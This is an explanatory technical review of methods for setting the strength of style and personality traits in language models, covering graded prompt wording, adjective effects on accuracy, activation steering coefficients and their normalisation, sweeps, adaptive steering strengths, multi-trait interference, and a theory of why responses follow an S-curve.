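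At extremely low openness, Flan-PaLM's updates also expressed conservative political views. That isn't surprising, because the adjectives for low openness include "socially conservative", as well as "unintelligent". The adjectives follow a psychologist's definition of openness, which covers more than most users would expect. A product team that used the whole list to make an assistant more curious would also be adjusting the assistant's politics.

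### Numbers with descriptions attached

*SAC* (Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) specifies the strength of each of 16 personality traits as a number from 1 to 5, with a set of adjectives for every level. For warmth, level 1 is "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring", level 3 is "friendly, attentive, genuinely supportive" and level 5 is "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive". The prompt gives all five descriptions, then the requested level.

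On GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, level 1 pushed the traits well below the model's default, level 3 left them near it, and level 5 pushed them well above. An assistant that is warm by default therefore becomes colder when it follows an instruction to be "mildly warm". A developer who wants "slightly" to mean an increase has to word it as a change, such as "slightly warmer than usual", or measure the default first and start the scale above it.

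The scale may be less smooth than Chittem and colleagues conclude. They tested only levels 1, 3 and 5, so their results don't show whether levels 2 and 4 fall in between. More importantly, the model was told its warmth level as a number from 1 to 5, then answered questions such as "How often do you cheer people up?" on the same scale. It could have produced a perfect response curve by repeating the number it was given. Chittem and colleagues acknowledge that questionnaire answers may not capture deeper behaviour, but copying is a more basic problem, and scoring free text would remove it.

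The comparison with an older method is also hard to interpret. That method describes a person who is high in the trait, without specifying a level, and it lowered the target trait in 11 of 16 cases for Claude and 10 of 16 for Gemini. Claude's warmth fell by 2.60 points on a five-point questionnaire after it read a description of a warm person. An effect that large in the wrong direction could mean there was an error in the prompt or the scoring, in which case the older method is a weak baseline.

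*Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) uses a finer scale, with trait values out of 100. One of its experiments sets a single trait to 100 and compares the questionnaire scores with those from prompts such as "You are an extraverted person." This tests whether a high number can produce a trait, but not whether 40 and 60 have different effects, and distinguishing such values is the reason for having a hundred levels.

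### What else moves

Raising one trait usually changes others. Chittem and colleagues found that raising warmth lowered distrust and reserve, and raising dutifulness raised orderliness. They interpret this as a sign that the models have learned how human traits go together. That may be right, but they also told the model in the prompt that adjusting one trait may affect others, which partly encourages the result. Serapio-García and colleagues set one trait at a time without this hint, and in the model they plotted, the other traits stayed fairly stable. Of these, conscientiousness and neuroticism changed the most, though less than when they were the target.

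Side effects can reach beyond personality. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) uses prompts that put "extremely" before every adjective, and found effects on capabilities and safety. Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, measured how single adjectives affect how often the model answers correctly. Accuracy is a different outcome from trait strength, but it matters to anyone who adds a tone instruction to an assistant that also has to get facts right.

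Malmqvist drew 100 common adjectives at random and tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 3 70B, Microsoft's phi-3 and DeepSeek-R1 on 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Malmqvist gave each model every question 200 times, with different subsets of the adjectives in the prompt, and then estimated each adjective's *Shapley value*. This is the average change in the chance of a correct answer when that adjective is added to a subset of the others. A value of −0.07 means the adjective lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

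Malmqvist concludes that a few adjectives have outsized effects on every model. This fits Llama 3 70B, where the ten strongest adjectives account for 29% of the total effect. It hardly fits phi-3, where the top ten account for 13%, close to the 10% that any ten would account for if all the adjectives were equally strong.

Malmqvist also found that the same adjectives tend to have large effects on models from the same family. He ranked the adjectives by the size of their effect, and the rankings for o3 and GPT-4o mini, both from OpenAI, had a correlation of 0.44, while those for models from different companies were close to unrelated. On another benchmark, two Llama 3 models of different sizes had a weaker correlation of 0.18. But a word that strongly affects two models can help one and harm the other. "Academic" was among the most helpful adjectives for o3 and the most harmful one for GPT-4o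 mini.

Many of these effects are tiny, however. In the follow-up test, the effect of "academic" on GPT-4o mini was −0.006, less than two questions out of 285. Malmqvist describes "active" as one of the most harmful words for o3, but its effect in the follow-up was +0.001. For phi-3 and Llama 3 70B, the adjective rankings on MMLU had almost no correlation with the same model's rankings on a set of science questions (0.002 and 0.019). Either an adjective's influence depends almost entirely on the task, or much of the ranking is noise. Noise is plausible, since 200 prompts per question is few for estimating 100 separate effects, and Malmqvist notes that the estimates for middling adjectives are less precise.

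The effects of position are larger and easier to believe. Moving the instruction from before the question to after it changed the effect of "sarcastic" on Llama 3 70B from −0.072 to −0.255, and that of "instructive" on DeepSeek-R1 from −0.067 to −0.244. Some of the 25-point loss for "sarcastic" may come from formatting, because Malmqvist's program had to find an answer letter in each reply and a sarcastic reply may not contain a clear one.

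Malmqvist also asked the model to play an expert with the trait. By the paper's count, this reversed the direction of the effect in 9 of 25 cases. Several of the reversals involve effects below 0.01. The expert prompt also added the word "extremely", so it changed the intensity as well as the framing.

The paper reports that adjectives interact in larger models, so that one can amplify, dampen or reverse another. The main text supports this with a map of how adjectives' effects correlate across questions. In o3, "academic" tends to help on the questions where "plain" hurts. This shows that the two words tend to have opposite effects, but the effect of using both could still be the sum of their separate effects. The tests with five traits at once are better evidence that instructions interfere with each other, because they compare the same words alone and in combination.

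### How a verbal scale fails

The most common failure is that two levels produce the same text. In the extreme case none of the levels differ, as when Labroo and colleagues asked Llama 3.2-11B for five levels of clarity and got an order no better than chance. A tester can check for this by showing a judge pairs of responses from neighbouring levels. If the judge picks the higher level only about half the time, the two levels are effectively the same. Making their wording more different may separate them, and if it doesn't, a scale with fewer levels is more accurate.

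A ceiling looks similar but appears only at the top of the scale. Once "extremely" has stopped working, more adverbs are unlikely to help, though a different adjective or a worked example might. The ceiling may also come from the model's default behaviour. In the dialogues that *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses, asking for a trait raised it clearly for openness and neuroticism but less for conscientiousness and agreeableness. Chat models already tend to sound agreeable and careful, which may leave little room to go up. If so, the useful part of an agreeableness scale lies below the default, and the designer should put more levels there.

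The opposite problem is overshoot, where "slightly more formal" makes a note to a colleague read like a solicitor's letter. The first increase in intensity changes the text a lot, and later increases change it only a little. Overshoot is easy to spot by comparing each response with the unmodified one. Stating the limit in the prompt can help, for example "more formal, but keep the contractions".

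None of the personality experiments above tests whether a level holds through a long conversation. Serapio-García and colleagues presented every questionnaire item separately, so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones, and their writing task took a single turn. They also note that models do worse as prompts grow longer, and that material at the beginning or towards the end has the most influence. An instruction at the start of a chat may therefore weaken as the conversation grows. A tester can check by scoring the first, tenth and thirtieth replies in the same conversations. Repeating the instruction near the end could prevent the weakening, but Malmqvist's results suggest that a later position can also strengthen an instruction, so the scale needs to be tested again with the repetition in place.

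The levels also need retesting when the model changes. The same nine levels took openness much higher in GPT-4o than in GPT-4o mini, so a scale tuned on one would be wrong on the other. The newest model in the graded-qualifier experiments is GPT-4o, and the newest in those with numbers and adjectives are Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and the old scores don't show how strongly any of them would express a trait at "a bit" or "4 out of 5". A team that keeps its prompts, judge and target scores can rerun the test on each new model and rewrite only the levels whose scores changed.

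## Setting the level with a steering coefficient

A designer with access to a model's activations can use one formality vector for all five of the email assistant's levels, instead of a separate phrase for each. The designer makes the vector, measures how formal the emails are at a range of coefficients, and chooses the coefficient that gives each level.

### Making the vector

The procedure starts with two sets of texts that differ in formality and as little else as possible. The model itself can write them. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues built an honesty vector from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake and a user asked about it. The model answered each one twice, under system prompts that were identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. For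 formality, the model could answer 50 emails twice, once formally and once casually. Labelled texts from an existing dataset also work. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), Zhu and Zhu built a politeness vector from 100 polite and 100 impolite sentences.

The subtraction also keeps any other difference between the two sets, such as topic. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For ten concepts, they built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another of the same size with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. With the biased set, the vector from subtracting averages had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), so it was mostly a topic vector. Its steering score, which combines concept, fluency and relevance, fell by 46%.

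Their remedy keeps only the parts of the vector along which the target concept's activations vary more than those of other concepts. This version used no topic labels and lost 12% on the biased set. A designer who controls the data can more simply use the same email requests for both sets.

Next, the designer reduces each text's activations at one layer to a single vector. Zhu and Zhu used the activation at the last token of the prompt, while Herbster and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of the response. The designer then subtracts the average vector for the casual texts from the average for the formal texts to get the formality vector.

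### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Researchers can't tell in advance which layer will work best, so they usually try several. Zhu and Zhu tried nine, spaced evenly from 10% to 90% of the model's depth. They tested each layer at each strength on 50 examples left out of the final evaluation. They kept the combination of layer and strength with the highest trait score among those that retained at least 80% of the model's normal accuracy on a general benchmark.

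The best layer for steering can depend on the strength, so it is important to test them together. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, Herbster and colleagues found that steering towards honesty worked best around layer 26 and steering towards compassion at layer 29. With high fixed coefficients, the compassion vector badly damaged coherence beyond layer 30.

Picking a layer by its Fisher ratio takes less compute. This ratio is the distance between the two sets' averages divided by the spread within each set. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* uses it to find the layer where the two sets are easiest to tell apart. That layer is a sensible place to start, but a push may change the text more at another layer.

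The designer also has to choose which tokens to steer. Steering the prompt's tokens changes how the model processes the request as well as how it answers, so if an assistant should understand an email normally but reply more formally, it is better to steer only the tokens it generates. Herbster and colleagues treated the choice of tokens as another setting to test.

### Why "coefficient 8" means nothing alone

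Suppose someone recommends a coefficient of 8 for formality. If the vector has length 1, the push has length 8. At a layer where activations have length 20, that is a push 40% as long as the activation itself. At a layer where they have length 200, it is 4%, and the email may not change at all. Activation lengths do vary considerably with depth and between model families, which is why Xenos and colleagues express the push as a fraction of the activation it changes:

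h ← h + α‖h‖v̂

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. The coefficient α is now the *relative strength*. A relative strength of 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long as the activation, at any layer of any model.

The coefficient someone reports also depends on how they scale the vector. The table shows a made-up example in which activations have length 100, the difference between the two averages has length 20, and the push has length 30.

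| What a coefficient of 1 adds | Coefficient for this push |
|---|---|
| The difference between the averages, unscaled | 1.5 |
| A vector of length 1 | 30 |
| A vector as long as the activation (relative strength) | 0.3 |

All three rows describe the same intervention. Herbster and colleagues use a convention close to the top row. They take the direction from a classifier trained to separate the two sets, and scale it so that a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by the gap between the sets' averages along that direction. For honesty, that is roughly the distance from a typical dishonest answer to a typical honest one. But the gap differs between traits, so a coefficient of 1 is a bigger push for some traits than for others.

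A coefficient's relative strength is the coefficient times the length of the vector it scales, divided by the length of the activation. If a recipe gives only the coefficient, the reader has to guess both lengths.

The choice of which activation's length to use matters less. Xenos and colleagues use the length of each token's own activation, while Zhu and Zhu use the average length at that layer over the examples that produced the vector. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured activations at the last prompt token in four models. Within a layer, the lengths typically varied by only 2.5% to 7.3% around the average, so the two conventions should give pushes of similar size, at least at that position.

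Relative strength makes the amount of steering comparable across models, but the same amount can still have different effects. In the blog post *Same recipe, different curves*, bamdad made formality vectors for several models in the same way. In Qwen2.5-7B, formality peaked at a relative strength of about 0.055 and then fell as the text broke down. In Llama-3.1-8B, formality kept rising until the text broke down, and the last coherent setting was 0.197, about 3.6 times as high. Qwen's best setting would therefore have been far too weak for Llama. The exact ratio may not hold up, because the post uses one vector per model and a crude word-based measure of formality.

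The best strength also varies between concepts in the same model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Xenos and colleagues picked the best of eleven strengths, from 0 to 1, for each of 50 concepts. For their own vectors, the chosen strengths ranged from 0 to 0.9, with most between 0.5 and 0.8. Some of this variation is probably noise, since two splits of the same truthfulness data led to strengths of 0.4 and 0.8 on Gemma-2-9B. Most of the chosen strengths are far above 0.197, where bamdad's formality vector reached its limit on a model of the same family and size. The vectors, concepts and tests of text quality differed between the two experiments, and relative strength doesn't correct for those differences. Relative strength is a good way to choose where to start a sweep, but each new vector still needs its own.

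### Turning a sweep into levels

A sweep runs the test described earlier at a series of strengths. It should include negative strengths, because a model that already writes formally may have most of its useful range below 0. The steps also need to be fairly small. Zhu and Zhu used strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation length, which is enough to find a setting that works but too coarse to show what happens between "slightly" and "very".

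Here is an invented sweep for the positive side of a formality control, with both scores out of 100.

| Relative strength | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait score | 10 | 14 | 35 | 68 | 80 | 74 |
| Coherence | 95 | 94 | 92 | 88 | 76 | 45 |

The designer first decides the lowest acceptable coherence score. If that floor is 85, the highest usable coefficient among those tested is 0.3. The trait score reaches 80 at a coefficient of 0.4, but coherence there is 76, which is below the floor. Linear interpolation suggests that coherence falls to 85 at about 0.325, but it is dropping quickly there, so 0.3 is safer.

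Within the usable range, the designer reads the curve backwards, from the score wanted to the strength that gives it. This is *inverting* the curve. For a target y between two measured scores y₁ and y₂, at strengths α₁ and α₂,

α = α₁ + (α₂ − α₁) × (y − y₁)/(y₂ − y₁)

A score of 50 lies between 35 at strength 0.2 and 68 at strength 0.3, so linear interpolation gives a strength of 0.2 + 0.1 × 15/33, or about 0.245. Finding a strength from a score this way works only where the score keeps rising with strength. Past the peak, one score can match two strengths, such as 74 at both 0.35 and 0.5, and the lower strength is better because the text is more coherent.

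To make five levels, the designer spaces five target scores evenly from 10 to 68 and uses the curve to find the strength that produces each one. The last two columns show the result of spacing the strengths evenly instead.

| Level | Target score | Strength for that score | Evenly spaced strength | Score it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 13 |
| 3 | 39 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 24.5 |
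| 4 | 53.5 | 0.256 | 0.225 | 43 |
| 5 | 68 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 68 |

With evenly spaced strengths, moving from level 1 to 2 adds 3 points and moving from 4 to 5 adds about 25, so a user would think the bottom of the slider was broken. After inversion, every step adds 14.5 points on average, although the first step takes up half of the range of strengths. The next section discusses why the response is nonlinear, but a designer can correct for this without knowing the cause.

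The inverted scale still needs to be tested on new prompts, because it relies on straight lines drawn between a few noisy averages. Measuring more strengths between 0.2 and 0.3, where the curve is steepest, would improve it most. The steepness also makes the scores of individual emails hard to predict. If one email's curve sits 0.03 to the right of the average, a strength of 0.245 gives it a score of about 40 instead of 50.

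Accuracy, as well as coherence, may limit how far the coefficient can be raised. When bamdad steered Qwen2.5-7B at a relative strength of 0.044, close to its best formality setting, its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 0.54 to 0.47, while its score on a general-knowledge test rose slightly. At 0.284, far past the point where the text broke down, both scores were 0. Llama-3.1-8B still scored 0.36 and 0.37 at that strength, down from 0.58 and 0.56. An assistant that has to get prices and dates right needs a minimum accuracy as well as a minimum coherence.

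### When the curve is flat

Sometimes a sweep shows almost no change at any strength. The model may not respond to that kind of steering, or the vector may be bad. On Mistral-7B, bamdad's formality curve was flat in both directions. Positive strengths had little room to raise the score, since the unsteered model already scored 4.83 on a scale from 0 to 5, but negative strengths barely lowered it either.

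To check the vector, bamdad recomputed it several times from random subsets of the training pairs. If the pairs contain a clear formality signal, the vectors should point in nearly the same direction each time. With 70% of the pairs, Mistral's sentiment vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.95. Its formality vectors had similarities of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69, so some pointed in nearly opposite directions. The flat curve is therefore weak evidence about whether Mistral can write more or less formally, because the sweep mostly measured the effect of noise.

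The evidence doesn't establish the post's further claim that more data couldn't fix this vector. Qwen's formality vectors also agreed poorly when built from 70% of the 69 pairs, at 0.64 or less, but reached 0.97 with 90%. The post gives no result for Mistral's formality vectors with 90%. The recipe also used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the data vary most. That line has no built-in positive end, so the method may cause some of the sign-flipping. Subtracting one average from another doesn't have this problem.

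High agreement can also be misleading, because any two subsets of 62 of the 69 pairs share at least 55 pairs. Their vectors will be similar even if the pairs are quite noisy. A harder test is to compare vectors from two non-overlapping halves of the pairs, or from newly collected pairs.

Resampling shows whether a vector is stable, but a stable vector can still represent the wrong thing, such as the topic of the formal texts. One quick check is to pass the vector through the last step of the model, which converts activations into scores for each token, and look at the highest-scoring words. Xenos and colleagues did this for a concept about dates in computer code. The plain difference vector gave "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while their filtered vector gave "datetime" and other date-related code. Another check is to steer with a random vector of the same length. If the random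 vector changes the trait score about as much as the real one, the effect isn't specific to the real vector's direction.

A vector can also score well by making the text worse. At an early layer of Mistral, bamdad measured an apparent formality change of 15.6 on a scale meant to run from 0 to 5. The text was degenerate, and the word-based measure had counted its repetition as formality.

### Letting the strength vary with the text

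A fixed strength steers a casual email and a formal one by the same amount. Several methods instead compute a strength for each prompt or token. Most come from safety work, which aims to change harmful text and leave other text alone.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier at each steered layer to distinguish activations from texts with the unwanted property from those of neutral texts. At each token, the method multiplies the push by the classifier's probability that the unwanted property is present. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets 90% of the full push, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets almost none.

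They tested this on toxic language in three small models, using 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences to train the classifiers. To compare methods fairly, they ran each one at the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering general-knowledge accuracy by more than 3%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary steering vector cut toxicity from 29.4% to 14.2%, and the same vector with the classifier cut it to 9.8%. The other two models also improved. Because the method barely steers neutral tokens, it can use a larger overall strength before general performance suffers.

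Dalili and colleagues compute two factors, each between 0 and 1, and multiply the size of the intervention by both. The alignment factor depends on how far a token's activation x already points in the wanted direction μ:

s = 1/(1 + e^(2κ cos(x, μ)))

The constant κ sets how sharply the factor changes with cosine similarity. If κ is 10, a token with a cosine similarity of −0.1 gets a factor of 0.88, and one with 0.1 gets 0.12. The other factor depends on how closely the prompt resembles the data that produced the steering directions. The method scores this resemblance and ranks the score against those of a set of reference prompts. With the threshold at 90%, a prompt that scores lower than 95% of the reference prompts gets half strength, and one that scores lower than all of them gets none. So a vector learned from trivia questions has little effect on a maths problem.

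The team combined these factors with a direction that changes from token to token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the full method raised a score for answers that are both truthful and informative from 43.0 to 68.1, compared with 61.0 for an ordinary steering vector. The team also added a simpler resemblance check to four steering methods on the same model. This check kept accuracy on maths and general knowledge close to normal, but it lowered scores on the truthfulness test by 1.8 to 4.5 points because it weakened some useful steering.

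The rules that Herbster and colleagues tested are perhaps the most interesting for a formality control, because the coefficient can set where a token ends up instead of how far it moves. The researchers project each activation onto the steering direction to score how honest that token looks, and steer only tokens that score below a threshold. One rule moves these tokens to a fixed target. The other reflects them across the threshold, so tokens further below it move further.

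Suppose the threshold is 0 and the target is 5. Tokens at −3 and −1 both move to 5 under the target rule, and to 3 and 1 under the reflection rule. A token at 2 stays where it is under both rules. A fixed push of 6 would move the three tokens to 3, 5 and 8, so the token that was already above the threshold would end up furthest from it.

When a system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to be dishonest, all three methods raised its honesty score to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence of 87 to 89. The fixed push reduced general ability the most and caused more repetition in long conversations. Herbster and colleagues also had a judge compare pairs of responses generated at five coefficients. The comparisons confirmed the order of the coefficients but did not confirm that they were evenly spaced.

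None of these experiments tested a middle amount of a style, so they don't show whether the rules would make a better scale. Removing toxicity has a natural stopping point, unlike setting formality to 3 out of 5. The target rule would also need to change for a control that can both raise and lower a trait, because it never moves a token that is already above the threshold. Under any of these rules, the coefficient no longer equals the push each token receives, so the designer has to measure the response curve again with the rule switched on.

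### Steering only the start, or fading out

Steering every token can do more damage as the text gets longer. Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, using steering strengths chosen on the first reply. With a plain difference vector, 65% of replies were at least somewhat fluent in the first three turns, but only 13% were in the last three, as the model began repeating itself. With their filtered vector, the figure fell only from 98% to 83%. A range of strengths that works for single replies may therefore be too wide for a chat.

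Zhu and Zhu tested whether steering can stop early. They steered the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four positions, and then let the model continue without any push. If the push makes "Dear Mr Lee" the likely opening, the model may go on formally because it is continuing a formal email. They compared this with a constant push and with two schedules that fade out. A linear schedule lowers the coefficient by equal amounts until it reaches 0, and an exponential one uses

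c_t = c₀e^(−t/128)

where t counts tokens from the end of the prompt. Under this schedule, the push is 37% of its starting size after 128 tokens and 14% after 256.

The tests covered four models and five tasks, including safety, positive sentiment, politeness and the format of a final answer. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and reduced accuracy less. A brief push at the start still changed how a model formatted its answer after a long stretch of reasoning. On OLMo 3 7B, the constant push and the fading schedules produced more of the trait on several tasks, but none was consistently better on both the trait and accuracy.

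Steering fewer tokens usually requires a stronger push. Zhu and Zhu derive how much stronger a push on a single token must be to have a similar effect on the model's attention, the mechanism by which later tokens draw on earlier ones. They multiply the original strength by the total attention that all the steered tokens would receive, then divide by the attention on the single token. If that token gets a fifth of the total, the push has to be five times as strong. The formula approximates the effect inside one layer, and they point out that it doesn't give the best strength for controlling behaviour.

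These results are more useful for switching a trait on than for setting its level. The judge gave each reply a yes-or-no label, such as polite or not, so the experiments don't show whether a one-token push can produce an intermediate level. An early push also can't correct an email that starts formally and later drifts. Scoring the opening and closing paragraphs separately at each strength would show whether the level lasts.

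### Setting several traits at once

Adding several trait vectors, each with its own coefficient, is a natural way to steer several traits at once. The traits can interfere with each other, though, as they did when one prompt set all five personality traits.

Part of the problem is that if two vectors at the same layer aren't perpendicular, pushing along one also moves the activation along the other. Suppose the warmth and formality vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.4 and the designer sets both to a relative strength of 0.3. The push along the formality direction is then 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the email comes out less formal than the slider setting indicates. In the invented sweep above, that drop would lower the formality score from 68 to about 31.

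Making the vectors perpendicular removes this overlap, but the combined push still grows with each vector added. Two perpendicular pushes of 0.3 add up to one of length 0.42, and five add up to 0.67. If coherence breaks down beyond 0.3 for one vector, combining five can make the text incoherent even when every slider is within its own safe range. Xenos and colleagues also cite recent findings that perpendicular vectors don't guarantee independent behaviour, because later layers can still mix their effects.

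Steering at different layers avoids adding the vectors directly, but steering at one layer changes the activations that later layers receive. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* describes this problem for the Big Five personality traits. Each trait's vector comes from a classifier trained on activations from the unsteered model, so a vector learned at a later layer may no longer match its trait once an earlier layer has been steered.

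The proposed fix trains the classifiers one after another. The first is trained on ordinary activations, and each later one on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the earlier vectors have pushed by random amounts. This should give directions that still work whatever the earlier sliders are set to. The researchers report a better trade-off between personality and perplexity than the methods they compared against, on Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen models. They don't report on their poster how much each trait moved when another slider changed, which a designer would need to know.

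Testing every combination is impractical, since five sliders with five levels each have 3,125 settings. The designer can instead sweep one slider at a time while holding the others all at their lowest, then middle, then highest levels. If the formality curve keeps its shape in all three conditions, one inverted scale is enough. If it shifts, the designer can narrow the ranges, or fit a separate scale for each condition and interpolate between them. The extreme combinations need a separate coherence check, because the total steering is strongest there.

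## Why the response to a coefficient is not a straight line

In the invented formality sweep, the first increase in strength added 4 points to the trait score, the third added 33, and the last lowered it. Real sweeps often bend in the same way. Much of the bend comes from the step where the model converts logits into probabilities. Each increase in the coefficient can add the same amount to a token's logit, but the token's probability can't keep growing by equal steps, because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1.

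Taimeskhanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) derived the shape of the curve mathematically, using a much simpler model in place of the language model.

### A model simple enough to solve

In the simplified model, a concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. The paper's example has nine tokens: three lowercase letters, three capitals and three Greek letters. The text so far, called the context, contains tokens from only one concept, such as "aab", but the next token can come from any concept. A token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of another concept, just as "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

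The theory uses a model without layers, which gives each context its own vector h and multiplies h by a matrix W to get the logits. The theory also assumes perfect training, so the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. The steering vector v is the average h of contexts with the trait minus the average h of contexts without it.

Adding αv to h adds αWv to the logits, and Wv is the difference between the average logits of the two sets of contexts. A logit is the logarithm of a token's probability plus a constant shared by every token, and a shared constant has no effect on the probabilities. Steering therefore adds αM(z) to the logit of each token z, where

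M(z) = average of log p(z) in trait contexts − average of log p(z) in the other contexts

A token that is equally likely in both sets has an M of 0. If it is 2.7 times as likely in the trait contexts, M is 1, and if it is 7.4 times as likely, M is 2. Adding αM(z) to a logit multiplies the token's probability by e^(αM(z)), and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again:

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

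### Three words

Suppose a model is choosing between three words while someone steers it towards happiness. "The" has a probability of 0.90 and M = 0, "glad" has a probability of 0.09 and M = 1, and "ecstatic" has a probability of 0.01 and M = 2. At a coefficient of 2, the formula leaves "the" at 0.90, multiplies "glad" by e² = 7.39 to get 0.665, and multiplies "ecstatic" by e⁴ = 54.6 to get 0.546. These values add up to 2.11, so the new probability of "glad" is 0.665/2.11, or about 0.32. The other rows are calculated the same way.

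| Coefficient | "the" | "glad" | "ecstatic" | Both trait words | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.81 |

As the coefficient rises, the combined probability of the two trait words follows an S-curve. It gains 0.16 in the first step, about 0.3 in each of the next two and 0.11 in the last. The wording also becomes less varied, and at a coefficient of 4 the model writes "ecstatic" 84% of the time.

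The probability of "glad" rises and then falls because a word gains probability only while its M is above the average M of all the words, weighted by their current probabilities. That average climbs with the coefficient and passes 1, the M of "glad", at a coefficient of about 2.25. At that coefficient, "glad" peaks at a probability of 0.32, and "the" and "ecstatic" are equally likely. "Ecstatic" has the highest M, so the average never passes it and "ecstatic" keeps gaining probability.

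A middling average doesn't guarantee moderate wording, which matters to anyone who wants a moderate setting. In the three-word example, "glad" is never the most likely word at any coefficient. The middle of the S-curve is a mixture of the neutral word and the extreme one, with "glad" in third place or close to it. If "glad" had started at 0.10, it would have briefly been the most likely word, so the exact result depends on the numbers. The example also leaves out that each word in a real email becomes part of the context for the next, so an early "ecstatic" would probably make more such words likely.

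Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that these patterns hold for any vocabulary that meets their assumptions. Most tokens have a single peak, but those with the highest M keep rising and those with the lowest keep falling. Tokens outside the trait peak at lower coefficients than trait tokens. They suggest that this creates a "sweet spot", where unrelated words are fading but the model still has several trait words to choose from.

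### The same push from different starting points

The S-curve becomes nearly straight on a different scale. The *log-odds* of the trait are log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the combined probability of the trait tokens. As the coefficient rises, the log-odds rise at a rate equal to the average M of the trait tokens minus the average M of the others. In the example this rate is 1.1 at the start and approaches 2 as "ecstatic" takes over. Converting log-odds to a probability gives

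P(α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r + ν(α))))

where r is the log-odds without steering and ν(α) is the total that steering has added. If the rate were constant, this would be an exact logistic curve.

The same curve can be written with tanh, a logistic curve stretched to run from −1 to 1. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, a tanh trend had already appeared in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024), which steered Llama 2 and Mistral models towards concepts such as truthfulness, humour and creativity. The theory explains the trend, but only for concepts that the vector represents properly. Von Rütte and colleagues couldn't elicit appropriateness, which means helping with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, because their vector did not separate it from compliance.

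Because the curve is steepest in the middle, the same coefficient has different effects on different prompts. Suppose a second prompt already invites cheerfulness, so that "the" starts with a probability of 0.60, "glad" with 0.36 and "ecstatic" with 0.04. A coefficient of 1 raises the trait's probability from 0.40 to 0.68, a gain of 28 percentage points, compared with 16 for the first prompt, even though the log-odds rise by 1.16 in both cases. The effect of steering an email assistant can vary in the same way even if its vector works perfectly, because some emails start closer to the steep part of the curve.

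The S-shape doesn't explain every uneven response. The Llama 2 corrigibility scores at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 have log-odds of −0.20, 0.28 and 1.59, so the second step is still much larger than the first. Averaging over many questions can distort the log-odds, but these scores are a reason to measure the curve instead of assuming it is logistic.

### What happens to other concepts

In the theory, the target concept gains probability that other concepts lose. A concept with none of the highest or lowest values of M may become more likely at first, but its probability goes to 0 as the coefficient grows. The paper's prose describes such concepts as returning to their unsteered level, which contradicts the limit in its theorem. An earlier theory by Park, Choe and Veitch predicts that the probabilities of other concepts stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the difference to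 the assumptions and definitions. They add that experiments may miss real changes, since a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand will still almost never appear in a sample.

At low coefficients, trait words can steadily gain probability while the sampled emails look unchanged, so steering may seem to have no effect at first and then suddenly start working.

Real concepts also overlap, unlike disjoint sets of tokens. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also changed a measure of anger, and the size of the effect varied systematically with the coefficient. Formality fits the assumption of disjoint tokens particularly badly, because "would" appears in formal and casual emails alike and much of what makes an email formal is its phrasing.

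### The cost starts small

*Cross-entropy* measures how poorly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, and perplexity is e raised to this number. For coefficients near 0, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that steering raises it by about

½ × Var(M) × α²

Var(M) is the variance of M over the model's next tokens, averaged over contexts. In the first three-word example it is 0.118. A coefficient of 0.1 raises cross-entropy by about 0.0006, and a coefficient of 0.2 raises it by 0.0025, about four times as much. The gain in the trait only roughly doubles, from 0.010 to 0.022. Each further increase of the same size therefore raises cross-entropy more for a similar gain in the trait.

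The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already predicts its training data as well as it can, so any change, in either direction, makes its predictions worse. The paper concludes that steering necessarily harms overall performance, but steering can still improve predictions on some of the text, as the wedding vector did on documents about weddings.

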